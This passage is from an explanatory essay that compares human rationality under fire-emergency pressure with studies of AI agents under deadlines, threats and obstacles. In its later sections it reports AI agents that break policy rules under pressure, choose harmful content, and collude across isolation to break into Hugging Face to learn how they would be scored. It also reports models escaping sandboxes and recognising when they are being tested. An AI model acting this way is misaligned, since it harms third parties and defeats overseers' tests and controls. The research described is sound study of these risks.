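h* = argmax over h in H of (E[u(h)] − E[c(h)])

H is the set of methods the person can use, E[u(h)] is the expected utility of the result of method h, and E[c(h)] is the expected loss from the time and effort it takes. "Argmax" means the method for which E[u(h)] minus E[c(h)] is largest. For the person on the fourth floor, checking the stairwell door for one minute scores 91 points, and leaving at once scores 80. If they do not know that a hot door can mean fire, the check is not in H, and leaving at once may be the best they can do.

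This allows someone to break an axiom and still be using the best method available. Lieder and Griffiths argue that it can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. But if researchers can decide how many points to deduct for thinking after seeing what someone did, they can excuse any choice. Suppose the person waits without thinking, which is worth 64 points, when a quick comparison would have led them to leave. A researcher can make waiting the best choice by deducting more than 16 points for making the comparison while frightened, or by leaving the comparison out of H.

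Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which methods are available to people and how much weight to give the time and effort of thinking. They could estimate that weight from how people respond to deadlines in one task, then use the same figure to predict what people do in another. If the prediction fails, so does the claim that people use their resources well, at least for that task.

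Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, warns against confusing a research method with a conclusion about people. Assuming that people make the best use of their resources can help a psychologist work out what their limits are, but the assumption is not evidence that they do. Lieder and Griffiths themselves write that people's shortcuts are unlikely to be perfectly resource-rational.

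In *Inquiry under bounds*, the philosopher David Thorstad develops a standard for judging how people think. He opposes what the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2024) calls the "Standard Picture", in which being rational only means having consistent or coherent attitudes. Following Herbert Simon, he distinguishes whether a belief or preference is rational from whether the person formed it in a rational way.

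In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, his summary on The Brains Blog, Thorstad gives two conditions for a rational inquiry. It must promote the most value on average, given the person's evidence, and the person must pursue it for the reasons that make it best. Someone who feels the stairwell door because a hot door suggests fire meets both conditions. Someone who touches it by accident while groping for a light switch may learn just as much but has not inquired rationally.

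The condition about reasons makes it harder to invent excuses. A researcher may find downsides that would have made waiting the best choice, but these excuse the person only if the person was responding to them.

### Four separate verdicts

Thorstad insists that inquiring well doesn't guarantee a well-supported belief and isn't required for one. A decision can likewise be good in one respect and bad in another, and people who argue about whether it was irrational are often judging different things. They may be judging the outcome, the choice given the person's beliefs, the beliefs given the evidence, or the procedure given the person's time and training.

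Suppose three residents on the fourth floor smell smoke on different nights, and each time the evidence supports a 0.2 chance of fire on the stairs. Ada moved in that afternoon. Fear makes her put the chance at 0.4, and she waits. Ben is also new. He puts the chance at 0.2 and thinks he should leave, but he is too frightened to open the door. Cleo has lived there for years and has often practised feeling the stairwell door for heat before going down. She puts the chance at 0.2 and leaves, but she forgets to check the door even though she has time.

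| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fire turned out to be | On the stairs | Elsewhere | On the stairs |
| Outcome | Good: 80, when leaving would have brought 0 | Poor: 60, when leaving would have brought 100 | Terrible: 0, when waiting would have brought 80 |
| Choice given beliefs | Good: waiting scored 68 and leaving 60 | Poor: waiting scored 64 and leaving 80 | Good: leaving scored 80 and waiting 64 |
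| Beliefs given evidence | Poor | Good | Good |
| Procedure given time and training | Reasonable | Reasonable until he had to act | Poor |

Ada had the best result even though she was the only one with a mistaken belief. Cleo's belief was accurate and she chose the better of the two options she considered, but she walked into the fire because she left out a check she had practised. Calling any of them just "rational" or "irrational" would hide what went wrong. Ada needed better information, Ben needed help to act on what he believed, and Cleo needed a reminder to check.

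Whether Ada's belief is irrational also depends on whether the evidence supports a figure as definite as 0.2. If it supported only a range from 0.1 to 0.5, her estimate of 0.4 would be acceptable. Gigerenzer (2001) points out that a probability for a single event doesn't specify which class of events that event belongs to. A resident might think of every smell of smoke in the building, most of them from burnt toast, while a firefighter might think only of the smells that led someone to call for help. They could reach very different figures without either reasoning badly.

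The disagreement over the *Vincennes* is clearer when the captain's choice is judged separately from his crew's beliefs. The senior officers who defended him were judging his choice given what his crew had told him. Their defence can be correct even though the crew believed the aircraft was descending when their own display showed otherwise.

### Judging after the event

Anyone who investigates a disaster already knows how it ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know the outcome of an event tend to think it was more predictable than people who don't. Other experiments have found that people rate a decision more highly when it turns out well, even if the person deciding had the same information. An investigator who knows that Cleo met a fire on the stairs may therefore feel that 0.2 was too low a probability, although the outcome doesn't change what Cleo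 could see or smell when she decided.

Outcomes are still evidence about how well people choose, but a single good outcome is usually weak evidence. Suppose half of all residents use a method that gets 90% of them out safely, and the other half use one that gets out 70%. If someone gets out safely, the chance that they used the better method rises only from 50% to 56%. If they don't, it falls from 50% to 25%, which is stronger evidence but far from proof. With records of hundreds of fires, an investigator could easily tell the two methods apart.

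The pilots in the simulator tests of Flight 1549 had the benefit of hindsight because they knew what was coming. In a fairer test, reviewers would get only the information the person had at each moment and say what they would do before learning the result. Even then, the reviewers are thinking calmly and know that the case is important enough to review.

### When fear is evidence and when it is an excuse

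Ada's fear would have been useful if it had been evidence about the fire. The odds of fire on the stairs are 1 to 4 before she takes her fear into account, and waiting becomes the better choice when they rise above 1 to 2. Her fear is therefore strong enough evidence to change the decision only if she is more than twice as likely to feel it when the fire is on the stairs as when it is elsewhere.

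If she would feel that afraid in 90% of fires on the stairs and 30% of fires elsewhere, her fear should raise the probability that the fire is on the stairs from 0.2 to 0.43, and she is right to wait. If the figures are 90% and 60%, the probability should rise only to 0.27, and she should leave. If smoke caused the fear and she has already taken the smoke into account, the fear adds no evidence, and counting it would exaggerate the danger. If a frightening film she saw earlier caused the fear, it is no evidence about the stairs.

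An experienced firefighter may have learned to feel uneasy at signs they cannot name, as the captain did before the floor collapsed. Most residents, without such training, can't know how often their fear is right, so they have little reason to let it change their estimate much.

Fear can also be useful without being accurate. Stich describes experiments in which rats ate harmless food with an unusual flavour and were then made ill by radiation. They avoided that flavour afterwards, even when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the food. He suspects that most illnesses in wild rats don't come from oddly flavoured food either, but natural selection could still favour the habit. If eating a poisonous food does a rat 100 times as much harm as avoiding a harmless one, the rat should avoid any food with more than about a 1% chance of being poisonous. It may therefore do better than a bolder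 rat even if 19 out of 20 foods it avoids are harmless.

This is a good defence of running from a rustle in the grass, but it works only if the cautious option is reasonably safe. On the fourth floor, both leaving and waiting can be dangerous. The one-third threshold already reflects how bad each outcome would be, so someone who also raises their estimate of the probability to be safe counts the danger twice.

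Ben's fear gave him no information that he acted on, since he still believed he should leave. At most, it excuses him. A justification shows that a choice was right, while an excuse removes some or all of the blame for a wrong one. If Ben could not open the door, he is not to blame, because "ought" implies "can", but staying was still the worse choice by 16 points.

It is hard to tell whether someone was unable to act or only found it very difficult. The experiments suggest that fear does not generally make a better choice impossible, but they did not involve mortal danger, so they are a weak basis for blaming someone who froze in a real fire.

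### Judging the preparation

Someone who could do no better during the emergency may have been able to do better beforehand. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel cannot steer, but we may still blame them for setting out exhausted. Spending a minute reading the fire notice on a quiet evening has almost no downside, but spending that minute during a fire loses 5 points and may be too late to help. If Ben had lived in the building for years and repeatedly skipped the fire drills, it would make more sense to criticize him for skipping them than for freezing.

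Often the preparation was someone else's job. Ada could not have read the notice if the landlord had never put one up. We cannot expect pilots to write a new checklist while their aircraft is falling, and the *Vincennes* crew did not choose to miss part of their training. In such cases, the landlord, the manufacturer and the navy had the time to think, so it is fairer to apply the stricter standards of decision theory to them.

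Hindsight can also distort judgments about preparation, because the missing step seems obvious after an accident. Whether Airbus should have written a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude depends on how likely such a failure seemed before Flight 1549, what else its engineers could have worked on, and how much a shorter checklist would have helped.

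## How AI agents respond to deadlines, threats and obstacles

People in emergencies are often frightened and short of time and options, so it is hard to tell which of these changed their choices. Researchers can separate such causes more easily in AI agents by changing one sentence of an agent's instructions, rerunning the task and comparing the results. They call many of these changes "pressure", but the changes do not all affect choices in the same way.

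### Words, rules and obstacles

Sometimes a researcher adds pressure only through wording, by putting "this is urgent" in the instructions without changing the task. In the fourth-floor example, this is like a neighbour shouting "Hurry!" The shout doesn't make the fire spread faster, but it may be evidence that the neighbour has seen something.

A rule with consequences changes the task itself. If an agent drops out of a game unless it earns enough points, its options lead to different outcomes, and a decision table for the game would contain different numbers. An agent that behaves differently under such a rule may simply be responding to those changes. A deadline also changes the task, as it does for someone deciding whether to use a staircase that will soon fill with smoke. But most deadlines in these experiments limit turns rather than seconds, so the agent has fewer moves left and just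 as much time to compute each one.

Obstacles can also build up while an agent works, as its tools fail, permitted routes turn out to be closed and it runs out of steps. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) calls this "agentic pressure" and stresses that it is a property of the agent's situation, not a psychological state. The crew of Flight 1549 faced something similar as they ruled out one runway after another.

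The experiments measure only what the models do and write, and these comparisons don't assume that a model feels fear. Fear can change a person's choice by altering their estimates, values or search for options, and instructions, rules and obstacles could alter the same things in a model even if it feels nothing.

### A nuclear crisis with and without a deadline

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then chose an actual one without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose choice had changed.

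The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses (33% won) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses (75% won) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses (38% won) |

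Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents took advantage. Payne scored the options on a scale where 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons, 850 is a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 is all-out war. The median of the highest points GPT-5.2 reached in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Claude's median was about 850 in both cases, so its losses under a deadline seem to have more to do with its opponents' behaviour than with its own.

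In one 12-turn game, Claude had a commanding lead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out war. GPT-5.2's only other all-out war was also accidental and came after it chose a final nuclear warning. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession.

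Payne suggests that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The game's rules for winning and losing may be a simpler explanation. Suppose a losing side has no chance if it holds back and a 10% chance if it uses nuclear weapons. If a win is worth 100 and any defeat is worth 0, using them scores 10 on average and holding back scores 0. If a defeat that includes nuclear war is instead worth −1,000, using them scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−1,000) = −890. A model that treats the crisis as a game to win could therefore escalate on the last turn without reasoning any worse than before. It also matters whether the models recognized that they were in a test.

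Payne also considers whether the models used nuclear weapons so readily because they lack the fear that influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He notes that emotional biases may be embedded in the human language that models learn from, so a model without feelings could still reproduce some of the effects of those biases. The tournament cannot test either idea, because no humans played in it.

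### How much 21 games can show

GPT-5.2's reversal comes from only 12 games. It lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If the deadline had made no difference and the six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance of losing all four without a deadline would be 3%, and the chance of a split that extreme in either direction would be 6%. The mix of opponents also differed, since three of the four games without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest player overall, while five of the eight with one were against Gemini. Against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 still went from three losses without a deadline to three wins with one.

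Payne points out that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. A game about whether a regime survives until turn 20 differs in many ways from one about the credibility of an alliance. A cleaner test would run the same story many times with a deadline and many times without one.

Repetition matters because models often answer the same question differently. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, crisis scenarios written by experts. They asked each question five times, shuffling the options each time. All five answers matched on only 43% of the questions about escalation. If Payne had replayed his games, some would probably have had different winners.

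Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by adding sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often. Even so, no model chose actual nuclear use in more than about 2% of its answers on escalation, whereas at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. The two figures measure different things, because a long game has a winner and gives each side many opportunities to escalate. But the gap is a good reason not to treat either rate as a model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

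Newer models have since replaced the three that played in the tournament. The tournament still shows that a model can look restrained in one set of scenarios and aggressive in another, but it is weak evidence about how current models behave.

### The threat of elimination

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, separated a rule from the language around it more carefully. Their agents earned points by posting memes about news events to online communities. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or presented false claims as facts. In the high-pressure version, the instructions set a higher target, said the agent had been losing, blamed it for losing and warned it would be removed from the simulation if it missed the target. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this version, by an average of 15 percentage points.

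The researchers gave three of the models the same 33 events and varied each part of the instructions separately to find out which part mattered. The last column shows the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to pursue points aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
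| Add threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Double the target | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Remove agents that miss the target, in calm language | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
| Add aggressive language to that rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |

The elimination rule raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, and it was the only single change with a clear effect. The evidence is moderate, because its interval only just excludes zero and the intervals for most of the other changes are wide enough to include increases of several points. In an earlier test, where the team added the parts one after another, elimination again had the largest effect, but the effect shrank when the team also told the agents that they had been losing. It is hard to see why more pressure would have less effect, so the results may vary a lot between runs.

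The agents chose harmful memes more often from the first round, before they had lost anything, so they seem to have responded to the description of the rule. Contestants on *Deal or No Deal*, by contrast, took more risks after things had gone badly.

Harmful memes did not even help the agents stay in the simulation. A harmless meme posted to the right community earned six times its base score, b. A harmful one earned the same multiple if it stayed up, but moderators removed 30% of harmful memes and deducted four times the base score for each. On average, a harmful meme earned 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b, half as much as a harmless meme with the same base score. Harmful memes tended to have slightly higher base scores, but in all 98 events the best harmful option had a lower expected score than the best harmless one. The agents did not know all these figures, but their instructions warned them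 about removal.

One of the paper's own tests is evidence against saying that the agents "trade ethics for survival", the possibility raised in its subtitle. When the three models advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they chose harmful memes 9 points more often on average, although their own place in the simulation was no longer at stake. The rule may therefore have changed what the models thought the task required, rather than making them protect themselves. The "harmful" category is also broad. The researchers sorted 380 of the memes that agents had chosen from it and judged 228 merely edgy.

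The agents' own stake seemed to affect what they wrote. Without the added pressure, GPT-5.1 mentioned some harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme, but under pressure it did so only 43% of the time. When models advised a client under pressure, they mentioned such concerns more often than when they played for themselves. The researchers measured this with a list of words such as "offensive" and "risky", which agreed only moderately with the verdicts of AI judges and can't show whether a model recognized a harm it didn't mention.

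### Bosses, clients and bonuses

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) compares how people and models respond to pressure from other people at work, using 1,200 short scenarios about hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. In one, a large customer will cancel its contract unless the company builds a special feature, which company policy forbids. The employee can follow the policy, break it or pass the decision to a superior. Five variants of each scenario add a reason to break the policy, such as a benefit to the business, the danger of losing other clients, loyalty to an old client, a private instruction from an executive, or a bonus for the employee.

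People followed the policy 71.8% of the time without an added reason and between 42% and 52% of the time with one, depending on the reason. The executive's instruction had the strongest effect, raising the rate at which people broke the policy from 10.9% to 33.4%. The prospect of personal gain raised it from 10.9% to 20.1%.

GPT-5 mostly reacted to an added reason by passing the decision upwards, which it did in 54% to 72% of cases, compared with 31.3% without one. It almost never broke the policy for personal gain, but it broke the policy in fewer than 4% of cases even without an added reason, so this result shows consistent behaviour more than resistance to temptation. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke the policy about 70% of the time without an added reason.

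The people in this study only imagined the bonus, and the model could not have received one. Imagined choices can differ from real ones, so people might give in more or less often if their own jobs were at stake. None of the five reasons was a time limit. Passing a decision up to a manager is sensible when the manager can answer the next day, but on the fourth floor there may be nobody to ask and no time to wait.

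Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 12 configurations. Each model played a senior associate on an audit team who had to estimate a figure in a company's accounts, such as how much customers would fail to pay. In one case, the company had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. After the model gave its estimate, someone told it, without evidence, that the figure was too high or too low. A good auditor should change an estimate only in response to evidence.

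The models' estimates depended heavily on who disagreed with them. The partner in charge of the audit changed the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12 configurations, while a colleague of equal rank and a reviewer from another firm each did so in seven. When the client's finance chief pushed for a figure closer to the company's own, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet did not move towards it in any trial. The models therefore seem to have responded to whether a person had an interest in the result, rather than whether that person was an insider.

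The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus rarely changed their answers unless someone pushed them towards the more cautious figure. Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemma changed theirs under pressure in either direction. Testing only whether the models resist pressure to be lenient would therefore miss how easily some of them become too cautious.

In some trials, the partner also hinted at a promotion, or the finance chief hinted at a job. These hints made the models change their estimates less. Compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length, a hint raised the share of cases in which the model referred the matter to someone more senior by 41 percentage points. This agrees with Kawarada and colleagues' findings for GPT-5. The hints may have had this effect partly because both also praised the model's work. In an earlier version of the experiment, approving words from the partner made the models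 less likely to change their estimates even without a hint.

Classic studies found that human auditors tend to shift their judgments towards what a superior or client wants, but Wang did not give people the same cases. The apparent contrast between people and models could therefore partly reflect differences between the experiments. The audit results still show that words alone can change a model's judgment, even though threatening language had no clear effect on the agents posting memes. The effect seems to depend on whether the words give the model an apparent reason to reconsider.

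### When permitted options run out

An agent that works over many steps may discover a conflict between its task and its rules only gradually, whereas in an office scenario the conflict is visible from the start. Jiang and Tang describe an agent that must get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning under a policy that forbids booking flights. It searches for trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, tries again and looks for alternatives. It then writes that the policy "leads to failure" and books a flight as an exception. Faced with the same dead end but no mention of urgency, the agent apologizes and says that no permitted route is available.

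The researchers tested agents on versions of this conflict in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and medicine. They measured the average share of rules an agent followed, and how often it reached its goal or correctly explained that the goal was impossible.

| | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
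| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |

GPT-4o broke more rules and succeeded more often, so it may have been trading compliance for success. Gemini got worse at both, so a deliberate trade cannot be the whole explanation. Gemini may also have lost track of the rules or made more mistakes as the tasks became harder. Asking GPT-4o to check its plan for violations did not help. Its rule-following still fell to 53%, and its written reasons contained slightly more excuses for breaking rules than before. The evidence for that increase is weak because GPT-4o rated the reasons itself.

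In a preliminary test, the researchers made travel-planning tasks run for more than 50 steps, or made the tools fail at random, without adding any urgent language. In both cases, agents followed fewer of the rules, particularly the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget. This shows that long and frustrating tasks can reduce rule-following even without urgent language. In the main experiment, the high-pressure tasks combined obstacles, urgent language and rules that blocked the easiest route, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

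One possible remedy is to hide failed attempts and urgent messages from the part of the system that makes plans. With this change, Gemini followed 56% of the rules under high pressure instead of 47%, but GPT-4o improved by less than two percentage points. Hiding failures may also remove information that is useful for planning. If the crew of Flight 1549 had not known that their attempts to restart the engines were failing, they would have felt less pressure but planned for the wrong situation.

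Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, express the idea as a ratio of the work an agent still has to do to the resources it has left. An agent that needs 20 more steps and has 40 left has a ratio of 0.5. If it uses 20 steps and failed tools raise the remaining work to 30, the ratio becomes 1.5, and the agent can no longer finish in the permitted way. They also multiply the ratio by a factor for urgent messages from the user. They present the formula as a conceptual aid, not something to calculate. The paper relies on the same experimental results as the earlier one, so it adds an explanation but no independent evidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also several generations old.

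### When the world does not wait

In all these experiments, the environment doesn't change while the model is computing. An agent with one turn left can reason for ten minutes without any change in the crisis, the client or the train timetable. Models are usually trained this way too. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), this works well for writing computer code, where the environment naturally stays still between actions.

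*Finding the Time to Think* (2026) formalizes the alternative, in which the environment moves forward one frame at fixed intervals, whatever the agent is doing. At each frame, the environment applies the action the agent has submitted or, if there isn't one, a default action, which is usually to do nothing. The goals and rewards stay the same. If a game runs at ten frames a second and the agent computes for 30 seconds, the environment applies the default action for 300 frames. Similarly, the person on the fourth floor is waiting by default while they think.

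These tests are therefore the closest match to human time pressure. They reproduce the loss from delay, but not the danger or fear. Researchers can also rerun the same task with the environment paused to see how much of a failure is due to time pressure.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that react quickly after a little reasoning with agents that plan at length. It tested them in three games that continue while the model reasons, including *Overcooked*, in which players prepare meals against the clock. A system that combined both methods beat each of them as the games became harder and faster. Sullenberger and his first officer divided their work in a similar way.

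The right amount of reasoning can also change within a single task. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) gives the example of *Tetris*. While a piece is high above the stack, a model has time to compare several positions for it, but it has to stop comparing early enough to move the piece into place. Checking the stairwell door involves the same trade-off. A model that always reasons for the same length of time will waste time in some positions and act too hastily in others.

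Current models still do badly on hard real-time tasks. On the 100 hardest in *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 9% at a very high reasoning setting and took an average of 7.2 minutes per attempt. At its low setting it passed 8% and took 4.3 minutes, so the extra reasoning made little difference to its pass rate. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5% and took 15.8 minutes. Models did better when the researchers paused the environment while the models reasoned, which is good evidence that delay caused some of the failures. Simpler controls also helped GPT-6 Luna on harder tasks, so some failures probably came from trouble carrying out a plan rather than too little time to make one.

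## What tests show about AI agents in use

Suppose the company that runs the fourth-floor resident's building wants an AI agent to answer emergency calls. The agent would read the smoke detectors, talk to residents and tell them what to do. As a test, the company gives a model the smoke table, and the model correctly recommends leaving. The company then has to decide what it can conclude from that answer about how the agent would handle a fire.

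To conclude that the agent would choose well, the company has to assume that the options in the test include the ones that would matter in a fire. It also has to assume that the model responds to the test as it would to a real call, and that one good answer means it would reliably give good answers. If any one of these assumptions is false, the agent could fail in use even though the other two hold.

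### Lotteries, matrix games and Newcomb's problem

The simplest tests are decision problems written as text. In a lottery question, the model chooses between gambles with stated odds, as Holt and Laury's volunteers did. In a matrix game, it gets a table of payoffs for itself and another player, like the one for the two neighbours on the narrow stairs.

A tester can change one number in such a problem, for example by raising the chance of fire on the stairs in the smoke table from 5% to 60% in small steps. A model that maximizes expected utility should switch from leaving to waiting when that chance reaches one third. If it switches at 20%, it is more cautious than the stated values justify, and if it goes back and forth, its choices are inconsistent.

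Some formal tests have no agreed right answer. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has already filled two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the chooser to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in place, so taking both adds $1,000 whatever the closed box holds. Philosophers disagree about which argument is correct, so a model's answer can show which one it follows but not whether it chose well. An AI agent can be in a similar position in real use, because people can run copies of it beforehand and act on what the copies do.

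In all these tests, the testers supplied the options. A model that gets the smoke table right may still not suggest asking the resident to feel the stairwell door. The tester could add that check to the table, but this would only test whether the model can recognize a good option once it is listed. The nuclear crisis simulation and *GAIN* had more detailed stories, but their researchers also wrote the list of choices.

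Tests of knowledge have a similar limit. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes an exam of 2,700 very difficult questions with short, definite answers that a computer can easily mark. Scale AI says a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

### Paid freelance work

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators consider the agent's result at least as good as a professional's. The agent gets no list of options, so it has to work out what to make and how.

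The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score was 2.5% when the index came out and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The table compares four models' scores on the index and on Humanity's Last Exam, using figures from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
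|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

Exam scores are at best a rough predictor of project scores. Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by less than seven points on the exam but scored almost twice as high on the projects. GPT-6 Astra scored eight points lower than Fable 5.1 on the exam and three points higher on the projects, although that lead could easily be chance.

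The index changed so much in 13 months that an old score is poor evidence of what agents can't do now. Better models account for only part of the improvement, because the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work. A company that runs the same model with different software may therefore get different results.

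Open-ended work is also harder to grade. On another test of office work in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a fixed list of criteria. But Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead, 1,800 to 1,785, on an Elo scale, which rates competitors by their wins and losses against one another, as in chess.

A good result also doesn't show how the agent achieved it. Jiang and Tang point out that most general tests of agents count only whether the agent reached its goal, so an agent that broke a safety rule to reach it still passes. The building company would want to know whether its agent had unlocked a door it should have left shut, even if everyone got out.

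### The Hugging Face break-in

Test designers can forbid an action without making it impossible. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

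The designers had in effect drawn up a table with two outcomes for each agent, finding the intended way in or failing. But for an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets, the intended way in did not exist. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. An agent whose only goal is to pass has nothing to lose by trying something else when the task is impossible.

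The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, not to steal answers. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they wrongly expected OpenAI to also check how they had found those answers, and they spent days trying to get around that check.

During an OpenAI test, AI agents carried out a real break-in at Hugging Face. According to the investigators, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A written question about whether such an attack is acceptable would have tested only whether they could recognize that.

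The incident is strong evidence that agents can find options their testers left out, but weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do something similar. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents made mistakes.

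Such behaviour is not unique to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at four developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by leaving a test environment. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times the agents ran.

Finding an unlisted option is sometimes good. Sullenberger did it when he landed on the Hudson, and the building company would want its agent to think of the stairwell door. A test with a closed list of options can't measure this ability, whether it would help or do harm.

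### Detecting evaluation awareness

The company's second assumption was that the model would treat a test like a real call. Many students in the mouse experiment doubted that the shocks were real. AI models often have better clues than the students did, because test scenarios tend to be unusually neat or dramatic. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

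The easiest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to read what it writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six models 1,000 questions from an honesty test and collected three answers to each. A separate AI model scored the answers from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for deliberately adapting to the test. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers scored 0.

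The researchers also looked inside the models for signs that they recognised tests. A model turns the text it is processing into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, telling it in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference between the two sets of activations to get a direction, then measured how far new prompts lay towards its "evaluator" end. When they compared a test question with an ordinary conversation, the test question lay closer to that end more than 70% of the time in every model, using the part of the model where the measure worked best. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The result suggests that the models distinguish tests from real use, but test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style,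 and the measure may partly reflect that.

The models' written answers correlated only weakly with this internal signal, always below 0.19, partly because so few answers mentioned a test, which limited how high the correlation could go. Still, an answer that doesn't mention a test is poor evidence that the model hasn't detected one.

Finally, the researchers pushed the activations of four of the models towards the "evaluator" end while the models were writing. This could raise the average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The internal signal can therefore affect what models say about being tested, but this result doesn't show whether it also affects how they act.

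AI models' suspicion that they are being tested is already a practical problem for testers. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

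The same article reports that Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), and most of the tasks were impossible without leaving it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The newer model may behave much better, or it may be better at spotting tests. Suppose Mythos 5.2 always behaved well when it suspected a test. If it suspected one in half the scenarios, its rate in the other half would be 6.2%. If it suspected one in 90% of them, its rate in the rest would be 31%, not far below that of Mythos 5.

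These shares are invented. There is some evidence for the more favourable explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3%, although it said less often that it suspected a test. But models can notice a test without mentioning it, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

### Why a stated belief is weak evidence of a cause

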